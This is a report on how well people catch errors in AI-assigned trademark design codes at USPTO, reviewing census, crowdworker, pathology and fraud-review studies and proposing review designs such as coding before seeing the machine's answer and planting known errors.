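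Even a properly random sample gives a misleading error rate if the office leaves out a category of error. USPTO's random reviews of continuing applications, which build on an inventor's earlier ones, found an error rate of about 17% in fiscal 2021 through 2023. Counting double patenting errors would have raised the rate to about 25%, but USPTO's annual performance reports had never included them. USPTO says those reports link to separate data that do. The choice of measure also affects the rate for patents overall. According to GAO, decisions in fiscal 2023 complied with each of the four main legal requirements 92% to 98% of the time, but with all four only 84% of the time.

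The inspector general then checked whether supervisors had corrected the errors that USPTO's quality office found. In a random sample of 65 erroneous decisions on continuing applications, supervisors hadn't corrected 23, or 35% (the 90% confidence interval is about 26% to 45%). Some departments explained that the applicant had since changed or dropped the claim. In 10 cases, though, USPTO had issued the patent after its reviewer reported that the examiner should have rejected a claim. USPTO's system automatically holds an approval when a reviewer finds that it breaks one of the four main requirements, but any manager in the examiner's department can release the hold, even if nobody has fixed the error.

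## How often people miss a machine's errors

In the 1980s, Statistics Sweden used a rule of thumb that reviewers who could see the codes clerks had assigned would leave about half of the wrong ones unchanged. In a recent experiment, people checking values labeled as AI output missed 18% of the easiest kind of error and 69% of the hardest.

The participants in these and similar studies were census clerks, crowdworkers and officials. None were trademark or patent classification staff. But some of the tasks were similar to checking a design code, so the results give an idea of how many of Class ACT's mistakes a USPTO employee is likely to catch.

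### Clerks who checked other clerks' codes

Census offices had this problem decades before AI. Their coders convert large volumes of written answers into numeric codes, and other clerks check the codes. *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) cites Fasteau and colleagues (1964) and Minton (1969) among the early work on controlling coding errors.

Harris, in *An Overview of the Quality Control Program*, summarized studies at the US Census Bureau and at his own agency, the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS). Reviewers who could see the first clerk's code tended to accept it. In some cases they accepted as many as 70% of the wrong codes, though they almost never changed a right code to a wrong one. Harris didn't identify the study behind the 70% figure, which is the worst result rather than a typical one.

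Swedish statisticians had more or less taken dependent review for granted before they learned of the Census Bureau's results. In 1967 they tested it on forms from the 1965 census that clerks had already coded and reviewed. Three especially skilled coders independently coded the forms again, and the statisticians treated a code as correct if at least two coders chose it. If all three disagreed, an expert decided.

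The single-digit code for each person's relationship to the head of the household was easy to assign, and the skilled coders disagreed about only 5 of 1,152 people. In one of the study's four samples, review cut the original clerks' errors on this code by 53%, from 19 to 9. The three-digit code for a person's industry was much harder, and the skilled coders all agreed on only 86% of cases. The clerks had made 80 errors on this code in 548 cases, and review cut them by 34%, to 53.

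These figures are probably a little unfair to the reviewers. When two skilled coders chose one industry code and the third chose another, a clerk who agreed with the third counted as wrong. Lyberg thought this exaggerated how ineffective the reviews were.

Later experiments gave similar results for coding. According to Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, reviewers missed at least 50% of the errors. People who checked an existing list of housing units did better, adding 81% of the units missing from it.

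That is a surprisingly good result for omissions, which are usually harder to find than wrong entries. But every home belongs on a housing list, so the checker only has to notice the missing one. An employee who looks at the KWIK PANTRY logo will notice the supermarket, but then has to decide whether it is prominent enough to need a code. The employee may take the codes already on the screen as the result of that decision.

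Missing half the errors does more damage when an office uses the review to accept or reject whole batches. Harris gives figures for a plan in which reviewers check 90 codes and accept the batch if they find no more than seven errors. If 14% of the codes in a batch are wrong, a reviewer who recognizes every error will find about 13 on average and accept the batch only 5% of the time. A reviewer who misses half of them will find about six and accept the batch 71% of the time.

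### Coding again without seeing the answer

NCHS avoided this by having its reviewers code a sample of records from scratch. In its three-way system, the original coder and two others independently coded the same records, and the code that at least two of them chose counted as correct. In a study of cause-of-death coding, all three agreed in about 90% of cases, and the code they agreed on was right 98.5% of the time. When only two agreed, their code was right just under 80% of the time.

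Independent reviewers can outvote a colleague who is right, because people can make the same mistake separately. Lyberg retells an example in which the instructions say to enter code 111 for one diagnosis, but to change it to 123 if the record also lists a second diagnosis. Two careless coders stop at 111, while a careful coder reads on, enters 123 and is marked wrong. Staff at the US health department tested whether poor coders harmed good coders' results and concluded that they didn't, though it must happen now and then.

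Cost is the bigger obstacle. In the 1965 Swedish census, even dependent review cost more than 20% as much as the original coding. In 1982, NCHS switched from three coders to two and called in a third only when the two disagreed. This change and smaller samples together cut the yearly cost of checking by 75%. But the smaller samples also raised the chance of accepting a batch with 10% errors from almost zero to 30%.

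By 1986 Statistics Sweden had mostly switched to independent review. According to Harris, dependent review works best for codes that need no judgment, such as sex, age or place of birth, while independent review is much more accurate for medical codes. Choosing the international class for an application that lists only shoes takes little judgment, much like coding place of birth. Design codes are more like medical codes, since the coder has to learn and interpret a long manual.

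### Checking values labeled as AI output

Clerks and software make different mistakes, and a reviewer may trust a machine more or less than a colleague. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States, who do small paid tasks online. Each checked greenhouse gas figures against ten tables from company reports. On a typical screen, they read that a company's "Scope 3" emissions for 2020 (indirect emissions, such as those from business travel) were 533 "according to the AI", and had to say whether this was correct. The researchers had actually prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong and why.

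| Error in the figure | How often participants caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelled number, such as confused digits | 82% |
| Number from the wrong year or type of emissions | About 77% |
| Number that breaks the definition rules | 31% |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen. One required the figure to cover the whole company. Participants still missed more than two-thirds of the errors they could find only by applying the rules.

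People who miss a misspelled number probably didn't look closely, but those who miss a breach of the rules may have looked closely and not understood it. Participants' responses to a table from BlackBerry support the second explanation. The figure given for the table was correct, but recognizing this required knowledge of two methods of accounting for purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants marked it as correct, and the rest wrongly overruled the supposed AI.

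A reviewer of design codes would see both kinds of error. A code for an eagle that isn't in the design is like the number from the wrong row, while a mistake about which elements are prominent is more like breaking the definition rules.

Trained staff should do better than crowdworkers on the hard errors. But the experiment may have made errors easier to notice than they are in an office, because it contained so many. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, and four of those had wrong figures. Participants judged only 66% to 68% of the seven correctly on average, and marking them all as incorrect would have scored 57%. At most seven of the ten tables contained an error, so each percentage in the table above depends on a few examples.

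Beck and colleagues made half the participants type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. These participants marked fewer figures as wrong, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was about the same. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect. Neither did the accuracy of the first three figures, which were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others.

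People who had expressed favorable views of AI in an earlier survey missed more errors than skeptics did. The researchers couldn't assign opinions at random, so some other difference between the two groups may be responsible. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not, so an office couldn't use review times to tell which decisions to doubt.

The experiment had no group that worked without the AI's figures. It shows how many errors people missed, but some of those people would have made the same mistakes unaided.

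### Choosing labels with and without suggestions

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) compared people working with and without assistance. The 410 crowdworkers read excerpts from small-group conversations and chose the themes that applied. The task resembles design coding because an excerpt can have several themes and the worker has to choose them from a fixed list.

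The main test used 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 in New York and a list of 20 themes. Five people labeled each excerpt. One group saw no suggestions. The other groups saw the labels that the language model GPT-4 had chosen, either as a list of tags, as a list that mentioned AI as the source, or as answers already highlighted on the form.

| Share of GPT-4's labels also chosen by | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
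|---|---|---|
| At least three of five people | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five people | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five people | 8% | 28–38% |

Telling participants that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. They took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though they spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. They felt more confident about their answers when they had suggestions.

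The experiment in the table measures how strongly suggestions influence people. Its numbers aren't error rates, because people disagree about which themes an excerpt contains, and GPT-4 may have been right about some labels that the unaided majority left out. The suggestions influenced participants enough to change the totals. Unaided participants found four excerpts in which someone based a decision about vaccination on data, while those who saw GPT-4's tags found 19. In the Scottish test of Consult, the ranking of themes held despite many individual errors, but a ranking might not hold if a model kept suggesting the same theme and reviewers kept accepting it.

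Suggestions can also make the software look more accurate than it is when it is tested against reviewers' labels. When Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the majority labels of people who worked unaided, its average F1 score was 0.47. When they scored the same GPT-4 labels against those of people who had seen them as suggestions, the average was 0.79. An office would inflate its results similarly if it tested its software against records that staff had corrected while seeing the software's codes. If the software gets 80% of codes right and reviewers fix a third of the errors, it will appear to be right about 93% of the time.

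GPT-4 is an old model, and a better one would presumably produce fewer bad labels, but that wouldn't make people any better at rejecting the ones that remain. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that subject experts might be harder to influence than crowdworkers, but they didn't test any experts.

### Officials who receive an algorithm's advice

Officials also use algorithms to predict how a person will behave or perform, and often they can't look up the right answer. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the third with civil servants. Participants made a hypothetical decision about teachers' contracts, using a prediction and other information that contradicted it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

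In all the experiments, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm's advice than the expert's. In the second experiment, they followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. The researchers call this selective adherence. The civil servants didn't show it, perhaps because a recent scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits had made them more alert to the problem.

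The experiment compared advice from an algorithm with advice from an expert, so finding no difference doesn't mean that people reliably catch an algorithm's errors. They could accept half of all bad predictions from each source and produce the same result. This is plausible because clerks in the census studies accepted many wrong codes from other clerks. People may tend to accept an answer that is already there, whoever or whatever supplied it.

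*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an experiment with about 1,400 professionals in hiring and banking in Italy and Germany. They were as likely to follow recommendations from a discriminatory system as from a fair one, so their oversight didn't remove the discrimination. A reviewer of a single application may have no way to notice this discrimination, because it becomes visible only across many applications. Someone who checks design codes one logo at a time would have the same difficulty noticing that the software regularly overlooks one kind of drawing.

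### Michigan's unemployment fraud cases

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer program to identify people who had claimed benefits fraudulently and to set their penalties. The program decided some cases by itself and referred others to an investigator. The agency later reviewed the cases of people who had received a fraud penalty and hadn't appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for decisions the program made alone and decisions that also involved staff.

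| How the agency originally decided | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The Associated Press (2017) had earlier reported a 93% error rate for the automatic decisions. That figure was based on 22,427 cases from a review the agency had not yet finished.

The table shows that sending a case to an investigator was a weak safeguard. The agency itself later withdrew 44% of the fraud findings that had gone through an investigator, compared with 85% of the others. The investigators may not account for that difference, because the agency didn't assign cases to the two groups at random, and the program may have referred a different sort of case to them.

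The review covered only people with a penalty, so it also left out everyone an investigator had cleared. Without those cases, it is impossible to calculate how many errors the investigators caught. Suppose the program sent them 1,000 accusations, of which 850 were wrong, the same share as among the automatic decisions. If investigators confirmed all 150 correct accusations and 118 of the wrong ones, 44% of the fraud findings would be wrong, and the investigators would have caught 86% of the errors. Now suppose that only 440 of the 1,000 accusations were wrong and the investigators confirmed every accusation. Again, 44% of the findings would be wrong, but the investigators would have caught none of the errors.

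*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim announcement, covers 14,454 cases that had some staff involvement. The agency had reversed 47.5% of them by then, and 72% of those reversals involved wage averaging, in which the agency took the wages an employer reported for a whole quarter and spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned $500 in every week of the claim.

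The US Department of Labor later disallowed the method. An investigator who followed the agency's practice at the time would have confirmed these accusations even without automation bias, because the investigator and the program used the same bad rule. Another 15% of the reversals resulted from information the agency got by contacting the claimant during the review. An investigator could perhaps have contacted the claimant in 2014, but the information wasn't in the file.

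According to the final announcement, most of the people whose findings the agency reversed had still received benefits they weren't entitled to, but hadn't intended to commit fraud. An investigator might have judged intent better than software, but the announcements don't show how often investigators tried to.

### Why the results differ

Difficulty has the clearest effect, because it shows up within single studies. The same Swedish review removed a larger share of errors from the household code than from the industry code, and Beck's participants caught misspelled numbers far more often than breaches of the rules. This is a problem for offices that use software to code records, because the software is likely to get the easy cases right, so the remaining errors will often be in cases that people find hard too.

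The studies are less helpful on how the machine's error rate affects the share of errors people miss. Beck's participants checked ten tables and encountered errors constantly, while a trademark employee might work for hours with only one wrong code in every 20 or 50. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that their task may have been too short to show the effects of fatigue. Their figures for easy errors are therefore probably optimistic for routine office work.

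People are also less likely to correct the machine when doing so takes more effort, as with those who had to unlock a prefilled tax field first. Beck's participants had to type one number that was usually in the table in front of them. If that discouraged some corrections, having to look up a missing design code in the manual may discourage more.

Studies also use different comparisons. The Swedish statisticians compared reviewers with an ideal reviewer who would have fixed everything, a standard by which nearly everyone does badly. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without an automated aid. In a simulated flight task, participants with the aid missed events that it failed to flag (omission errors) and followed its advice when their instruments contradicted it (commission errors). Participants without the aid monitored the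 instruments better, so the aid caused some of the failures in that experiment.

That result may not carry over to coding. The flight instruments were accurate and easy to read, so an unaided person could do the task almost perfectly. Unaided coders are far from perfect. When Swedish census coders recoded the same material after a few weeks, they sometimes disagreed with their own earlier codes in more than 10% of cases.

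### When assisted review beats unaided work

A reviewer who misses most of a machine's errors can still produce better records than a person who works alone. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics test, the neural network coded 69.8% of injury events correctly and the manual process 52.4%. If staff reviewed the network's codes, left the correct ones alone and removed only 34% of the errors, as the Swedish reviewers did for industry, about 80% of the codes would be right. That review would be poor by the Swedish statisticians' standard, but the codes would be much more accurate than those from the manual process.

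Lyberg used similar arithmetic to argue that offices wrongly assign their best coders to review. Suppose one group of coders gets 10% of codes wrong and another gets 20% wrong, and each group catches half of the errors it reviews. Managers usually have the better group review the other's work, which leaves 10% of the codes wrong. If the better group codes first and the weaker group reviews, only 5% are wrong. Lyberg had some evidence that the share of errors caught was fairly stable, but managers resisted having the better group code first. By the same reasoning, if the software codes more accurately than the people, it should code first and they should review its work.

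The argument depends on reviewers leaving correct codes alone, which matters more as software improves. If software gets 970 of 1,000 codes right, and reviewers fix 15 of the 30 errors but wrongly change 2% of the correct codes, they add 19 errors. The records then contain 34 errors, four more than before review. The clerks in Harris's summary almost never changed a right code to a wrong one, but most of Beck's participants rejected the correct BlackBerry figure.

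Assisted review may also produce a different kind of error. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which errors were more systematic in machine-labeled data that people had corrected, and more random in data that people had labeled unaided. When coders occasionally forget the supermarket code, a search for supermarkets will miss a few logos of every style. But if software consistently fails to recognize supermarkets drawn in a few abstract lines, and reviewers accept the result, the search will miss nearly all the logos drawn that way. An office that uses the software could therefore have fewer errors in total and still be worse for an applicant whose competitor has an abstract logo.

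USPTO could test its own staff by having some employees code a few hundred new logos with Class ACT's codes on screen and others code the same logos without them. It could then score both groups against codes from an independent panel of experts.

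## Changes to review that help people find more errors

An office can change what its reviewers see, what they must do before accepting a code, how much time they have, and whether anyone checks their work. Researchers have tested most of these changes, but rarely on classification codes. Some helped, but others made people accept more wrong answers.

### Why rare errors are hard to find

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. As an office's software improves and wrong codes become rarer, reviewers will probably miss a larger share of those that remain.

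*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed 51.1% of those cells on average. When cancerous cells were more common, students missed a smaller share of them but raised more false alarms.

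An office can't assume that last year's detection rate still holds after a software update, because reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer. Suppose software gets 4% of 250,000 records wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the 10,000 errors, which leaves 4,000. If a new version gets only 2% wrong but reviewers catch only 20% of the 5,000 errors, 4,000 still remain. These rates are invented, and the real drop in detection may be smaller.

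Error rates of this size are realistic for language models. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a test of AI summaries of clinical records in which 3.45% of cases had an omission. A reviewer would read about 29 summaries for each one with an omission.

Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. In the cell experiment, a majority vote of seven students missed more cancerous cells than a single student did when only 10% of the cells were cancerous. Suppose three reviewers each have a 40% chance of spotting an error, independently of one another. If the majority decides, they catch the error only 35% of the time. If one objection is enough to reopen the record, they catch it 78% of the time, but they also raise more false alarms.

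*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists other remedies that failed. Making people wait before they could answer didn't eliminate the effect. Showing them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at didn't reduce it. Filming them improved detection overall, but they still did worse when targets were rare.

### Inserting known errors

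Airport screeners have an extreme version of this problem, since almost no bags contain a bomb. Many airports use threat image projection, which adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. Many countries require the system, and airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too much, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

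Becker's team studied whether such tests also help people find real targets. Students looked for a letter T among L-shaped figures in 250 displays, only a tenth of which had a T. The students found more of the real Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays with a T and told them afterward where it was. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often the extra displays contained it.

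If a trademark office such as USPTO planted only wrong codes, such as an eagle code on a supermarket logo, its staff might get better at spotting wrong codes but no better at noticing missing ones. It would have to plant omissions too, by taking records that experts had coded and hiding one of the correct codes. It should hide the code only on the reviewer's screen, because changing the live record would affect other people's searches. Adding one test for every five real records would increase the workload by a fifth.

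Known cases can also shift the balance between misses and false alarms. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app where users compete for prizes by labeling medical images. The app mixed known images, which came with feedback, with unlabeled images, and 20% of the unlabeled images showed cancerous cells. When half of the known images showed cancerous cells instead of 20%, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabeled images but raised more false alarms. A trademark office with accurate software should probably use a smaller share of errors in its known cases, because a false alarm can lead a reviewer to delete a correct code.

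Some participants gave a probability instead of answering yes or no. The researchers corrected each person's estimates using the known images, then averaged nine people's estimates for each image. The averages were still far too low. Of the images with an average between about 29% and 43%, roughly 75% were cancerous. After the researchers also corrected the averages, the group missed about 9% of cancerous cells, compared with 28% for nine yes-or-no answers. A trademark office won't pay nine people to check each logo, but it can use a single reviewer's estimate, such as "probably complete, 70%", to decide which records to check again.

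Planted errors also let an office estimate its detection rate, which it can't calculate from its log of corrections. If reviewers find 55 of 100 planted errors and correct 1,100 real ones, the records probably contained about 2,000 real errors, so about 900 remain. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that some of the airport images look unrealistic. Reviewers who learn to recognize fakes will appear better at finding real errors than they are.

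The office should count a planted error as found only if the reviewer corrects the record. *EduPanel* (2026) reports a test in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. But they changed their own ratings only slightly more often after a planted error (21% of the time) than after a correct rating (17%).

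### Coding before seeing the machine's answer

Class ACT's codes can't influence an employee who codes a logo before seeing them. Coding the logo first is also the surest way to find a code that Class ACT missed. Similarly, *From Process to Evidence* (2026) says that a lawyer can find a precedent missing from an AI's draft only by redoing the research.

An office could have employees code a random 5% of records from scratch, then ask a specialist to resolve any differences between their codes and the software's. For 250,000 records, that means coding 12,500, which would take about 2,100 hours if each takes ten minutes, which is a guess. A one-minute look at every record would take about twice as long. Coding from scratch would expose omissions that the quick look misses, but it would correct them only in that 5%. The office would have to act on what it learned, for instance by retraining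 the software or sending staff more of the kinds of logos that the software often miscodes.

The office could also ask reviewers for a quick first judgment on every record before they see the AI's suggestion. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labeled short texts in several languages, had annotators label each text before they saw the language model's labels. This was meant to avoid anchoring, the pull of an answer that people have already seen. An expert later reviewed a set of disagreements. The model had found some examples that the annotators had overlooked, so its labels were still useful as a second opinion.

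*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which people were less likely to rely too much on AI when they decided before seeing its advice. But deciding first takes longer. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment in which people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the AI's advice before deciding.

A first judgment may also be of little use if people have no time to think about it. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people 10 or 30 minutes to read a set of documents and write a reasoned decision on a civic question. Some could use a chatbot for the first third of the time, some throughout, some only in the last third, and some not at all. Participants' scores mostly reflect how many valid arguments they made.

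| Chatbot available | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

When people had 10 minutes to write an essay, those who had to start alone and got the chatbot late did worst. With 30 minutes, those who started alone scored about a point higher than the others, though the differences between individual groups weren't statistically significant. Extra time helped people who had formed their own view much more than people who had the chatbot from the start. A trademark employee with 20 seconds per logo probably also has too little time to form much of a view, although checking a code is very different from writing an essay.

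### Requiring a reason or a correction

Some systems don't let people accept an AI's output until they have answered a question about it. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites studies in which prompting people to deliberate reduced their overreliance, although they rated the systems that did this less favorably.

A newer test had less encouraging results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed a language model's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a deliberate error. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

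People asked to look for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people asked to consider changes, but neither group did significantly better than people who were given no question. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for the task and for participants' attitudes and experience, the assumptions group was less accurate than the group without questions. They still recommend questions about assumptions, which seems premature.

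A requirement that applies only to people who disagree with the machine can also discourage corrections, as it did in the emissions experiment. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the machine's answers and another correct the bad ones. At a trademark office, a reviewer could click "something is missing" and let a specialist find the missing code.

Alternatively, the office could make agreeing take as much effort as disagreeing. The reviewer might have to click each element of the drawing and either match it to a code or mark it as not prominent. This would probably work better than asking for written reasons, which patent examiners often left out of their challenges even when the rules required them.

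### Highlights, explanations and sources

Software can mark the parts of its answer that are most likely to be wrong, so the reviewer doesn't have to check everything equally closely. *SpanUQ* (2026) presents a method for doing this in text, but warns that a user who sees a few highlighted passages may assume that someone has checked the rest. The method is weakest on confident errors, where a model makes the same false claim every time.

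Highlighting also cannot show reviewers that a design code is missing, because a missing code has no field to highlight. The software could instead list codes that similar-looking logos have and the logo under review lacks. If most logos that resemble the grocer's have a supermarket code, the reviewer would have a reason to consider adding it.

Software can also flag whole records, but people then need to check some unflagged records too. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps low-income Americans buy food. If staff reviewed only the cases the AI flagged, 17 to 21 jurisdictions would meet the target for payment errors, depending on how many of the detectable errors the AI caught. If staff also gave unflagged cases an ordinary review, 25 to 27 would meet it.

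In the simulation, flagged cases didn't get that ordinary review, so nobody else could catch the errors staff missed. When staff corrected 60% of the real errors in flagged cases instead of 80%, the number of jurisdictions that met the target under the combined plan fell to 24. A flag can therefore do harm if it sends a record to a hurried reviewer instead of through ordinary review.

Showing people explanations for an AI's answers can make them more willing to accept wrong ones. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants saw only an AI's prediction and others also saw an explanation. Participants with explanations relied on the AI more, largely when it was wrong, and their decisions were no more accurate. Those with the most persuasive explanations also took much longer.

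According to research summarized in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce overreliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task unaided. For example, Class ACT could outline the shape it wrongly coded as an eagle, and the reviewer would see at once that it's part of a shop sign. A fluent paragraph about birds of prey would take longer to read and might persuade the reviewer to accept the wrong code. Neither explanation would help with the missing supermarket code, because the software made no suggestion to explain.

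Reviewers also need something to check an answer against. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that participants who saw neither sources nor an explanation agreed with 78.2% of a language model's wrong answers. The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so the figure is unusually high. For design codes, the natural source is the entry in the code manual, but displaying it may not be enough, since many of Beck's participants failed to apply rules that were on their screens.

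### More time

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment on AI advice in pathology, the study of tissue samples. Under time pressure, participants' average reliance on the advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 means adopting the AI's estimate completely. The increase is modest, and the comparison included only 28 people.

Giving people more time doesn't reliably make them more accurate. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer more often kept their own answer when the AI was wrong, but they also rejected more of its correct advice. Slower participants in the emissions experiment likewise caught more errors and rejected more correct figures. Participants in both studies chose their own pace, so the slower ones may simply have been more suspicious.

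Extra minutes of review add up over 250,000 records. Given the essay experiment, an office would probably get more from that time if reviewers used it to form their own view before seeing the codes. If the office also sets a daily quota, it should count a record coded from scratch as several ordinary ones, so that reviewers don't lose credit for doing the slower job properly.

### Making reviewers answer for accuracy

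*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accountability, the task and the interface among the things that seem to affect how strong automation bias is. Reviewers who expect someone to check their work should be more careful, but recent experiments show that pressure can make people either more or less careful.

In *Raising the Stakes*, participants tended to defer more to the AI's wrong advice when the stakes were higher, although this was only a trend. By contrast, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) found that participants followed the AI's advice 4.5 percentage points less often when they cared about how they looked to others, and their performance fell by 2.7 points. The AI was right 85% of the time, but when participants rejected its advice, their own answers were right only about 25% of the time.

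The bonus in the emissions experiment had no clear effect, but it was less than a pound. *Is That Clear?* cites research in which people relied less on bad advice when checking the advice was more worthwhile.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and no evidence in four. In all four, experts did tasks from their own field. Among the other nine, the studies with experts and realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of the bias. The survey's explanation is that many other participants had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly. Experts also know more, so incentives may not fully explain the difference.

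The kinds of mistakes an office counts probably matter more than how much pressure it puts on reviewers. A reviewer is safest changing nothing if the supervisor rechecks only changed codes, and safest objecting to everything if the supervisor counts only missed errors. A fair score includes both missed errors and wrong changes, which an office can measure by mixing planted errors with records that experts have confirmed are correct.

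### How many errors several checks leave

A filing goes through several checks, so each one doesn't have to be very good. Suppose N records have an error rate of e, and three checks find shares d1, d2 and d3 of the errors that reach them. The number of errors left is

N × e × (1 − d1) × (1 − d2) × (1 − d3)

For 250,000 records with an error rate of 4%, that starts with 10,000 errors. If applicants catch 20%, agency staff 60% and examiners 30%, the calculation is 10,000 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7, which leaves 2,240. (These detection rates are invented.)

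That result assumes that an error that gets past one check is no harder for the next person to find. If applicants and examiners catch only errors that staff would catch anyway, 4,000 errors remain, which is 1,760 more than the office expected, even though each group caught the same share of the original errors.

Differences in difficulty alone can cause much of this overlap. Suppose half of the 10,000 errors are easy and half are hard, and each of two reviewers catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each reviewer catches 50% overall, so the formula predicts that 2,500 errors will remain. But 50 easy errors and 4,050 hard ones remain, 4,100 in total.

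The overlap gets worse when every reviewer sees the same suggestion. If Class ACT suggests three plausible codes but leaves out the one for supermarkets, the employee and the examiner both start from a list that looks complete. They may agree only because the same list influenced them both, so their agreement is weak evidence that the codes are right. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a case in which a lawyer's filing cited decisions that didn't exist, and the trial court relied on them in an order that an appeals court later vacated.

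A second AI reviewer doesn't solve this if it sees the first one's answer. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) gave language models items from industry data along with an earlier label. Wrong labels blocked 48% of the corrections the models would otherwise have made, and turned about 10% of their correct judgments into wrong ones. A second model should therefore code the logo without the first model's codes in its prompt.

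Language models may be poor at finding omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested five kinds of remedy for models that overlooked missing information in AI-written clinical notes, and none made the models usable for checking individual notes. The paper also cites a study by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though only a quarter to a third of each. People may still be the better choice for finding omissions.

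An office can measure how much two groups of reviewers overlap in the errors they find by showing the same planted errors to each group separately. For example, if one group finds 60 of 100 errors and the other finds 30, about 18 should be found by both, provided the groups' misses are independent. If the first group found all 30 of the errors that the second group did, the second group adds nothing for errors of that kind.

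### Reviewing the KWIK PANTRY record

The grocer's record has a wrong eagle code and lacks the codes for a supermarket and for touching rectangles. A reviewer could start with only the drawing on screen and type "star, two touching rectangles, supermarket". The system would then show Class ACT's codes next to this list, and the reviewer could see that the supermarket has no code and that the eagle code matches nothing on the list.

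The rectangles are harder because they already have two codes, and the reviewer might not know that touching rectangles need a third. The system could display every rectangle code in the manual when the reviewer types "rectangle". This step takes much less time than coding the logo from scratch, because the reviewer names the elements in plain words and looks up only the codes in dispute.

| Field | Suggested review | Reason |
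|---|---|---|
| Design codes | List the elements before seeing the codes | Missing codes are hard to notice, and prominence is a matter of judgment |
| Pseudo marks | Write down likely spellings before seeing the suggestions | A missing spelling is just as hard to notice |
| International class | Check the machine's answer, except for vague or mixed lists of goods | A simple list usually has one correct class |
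| Mark description | Compare it with the reviewer's list of elements | The list exposes anything the description omits |
| Color claim | Compare it with the drawing, and ask the applicant to confirm it | Only the applicant knows which colors the business will use |

Independent coding is most worthwhile for design codes and pseudo marks. Staff can write a pseudo mark for a name like KWIK PANTRY in seconds, so they could do this for every application. If there isn't time to list the elements of every logo, the office should start with logos that have no words, since searchers can't find those by name.

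## Who answers for an error: rules, audits and records

Suppose nobody adds the supermarket code to the grocer's record, and the USPTO registers the delivery company's similar logo. The grocer signed the application and so answers for the description. Responsibility for the missing code is harder to assign, because Class ACT left it out, an employee may have opened the record without noticing the omission, and a manager decided how long that employee could spend on the record.

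Governments have written rules about human oversight of AI, but most of these rules cover only tools that help make important decisions about people, such as whether they get a benefit. A design code affects which logos an examiner sees, but the examiner makes the decision. Classification tools therefore tend to fall outside the rules or near the edge of what they cover.

### Whether Class ACT counts as high-impact

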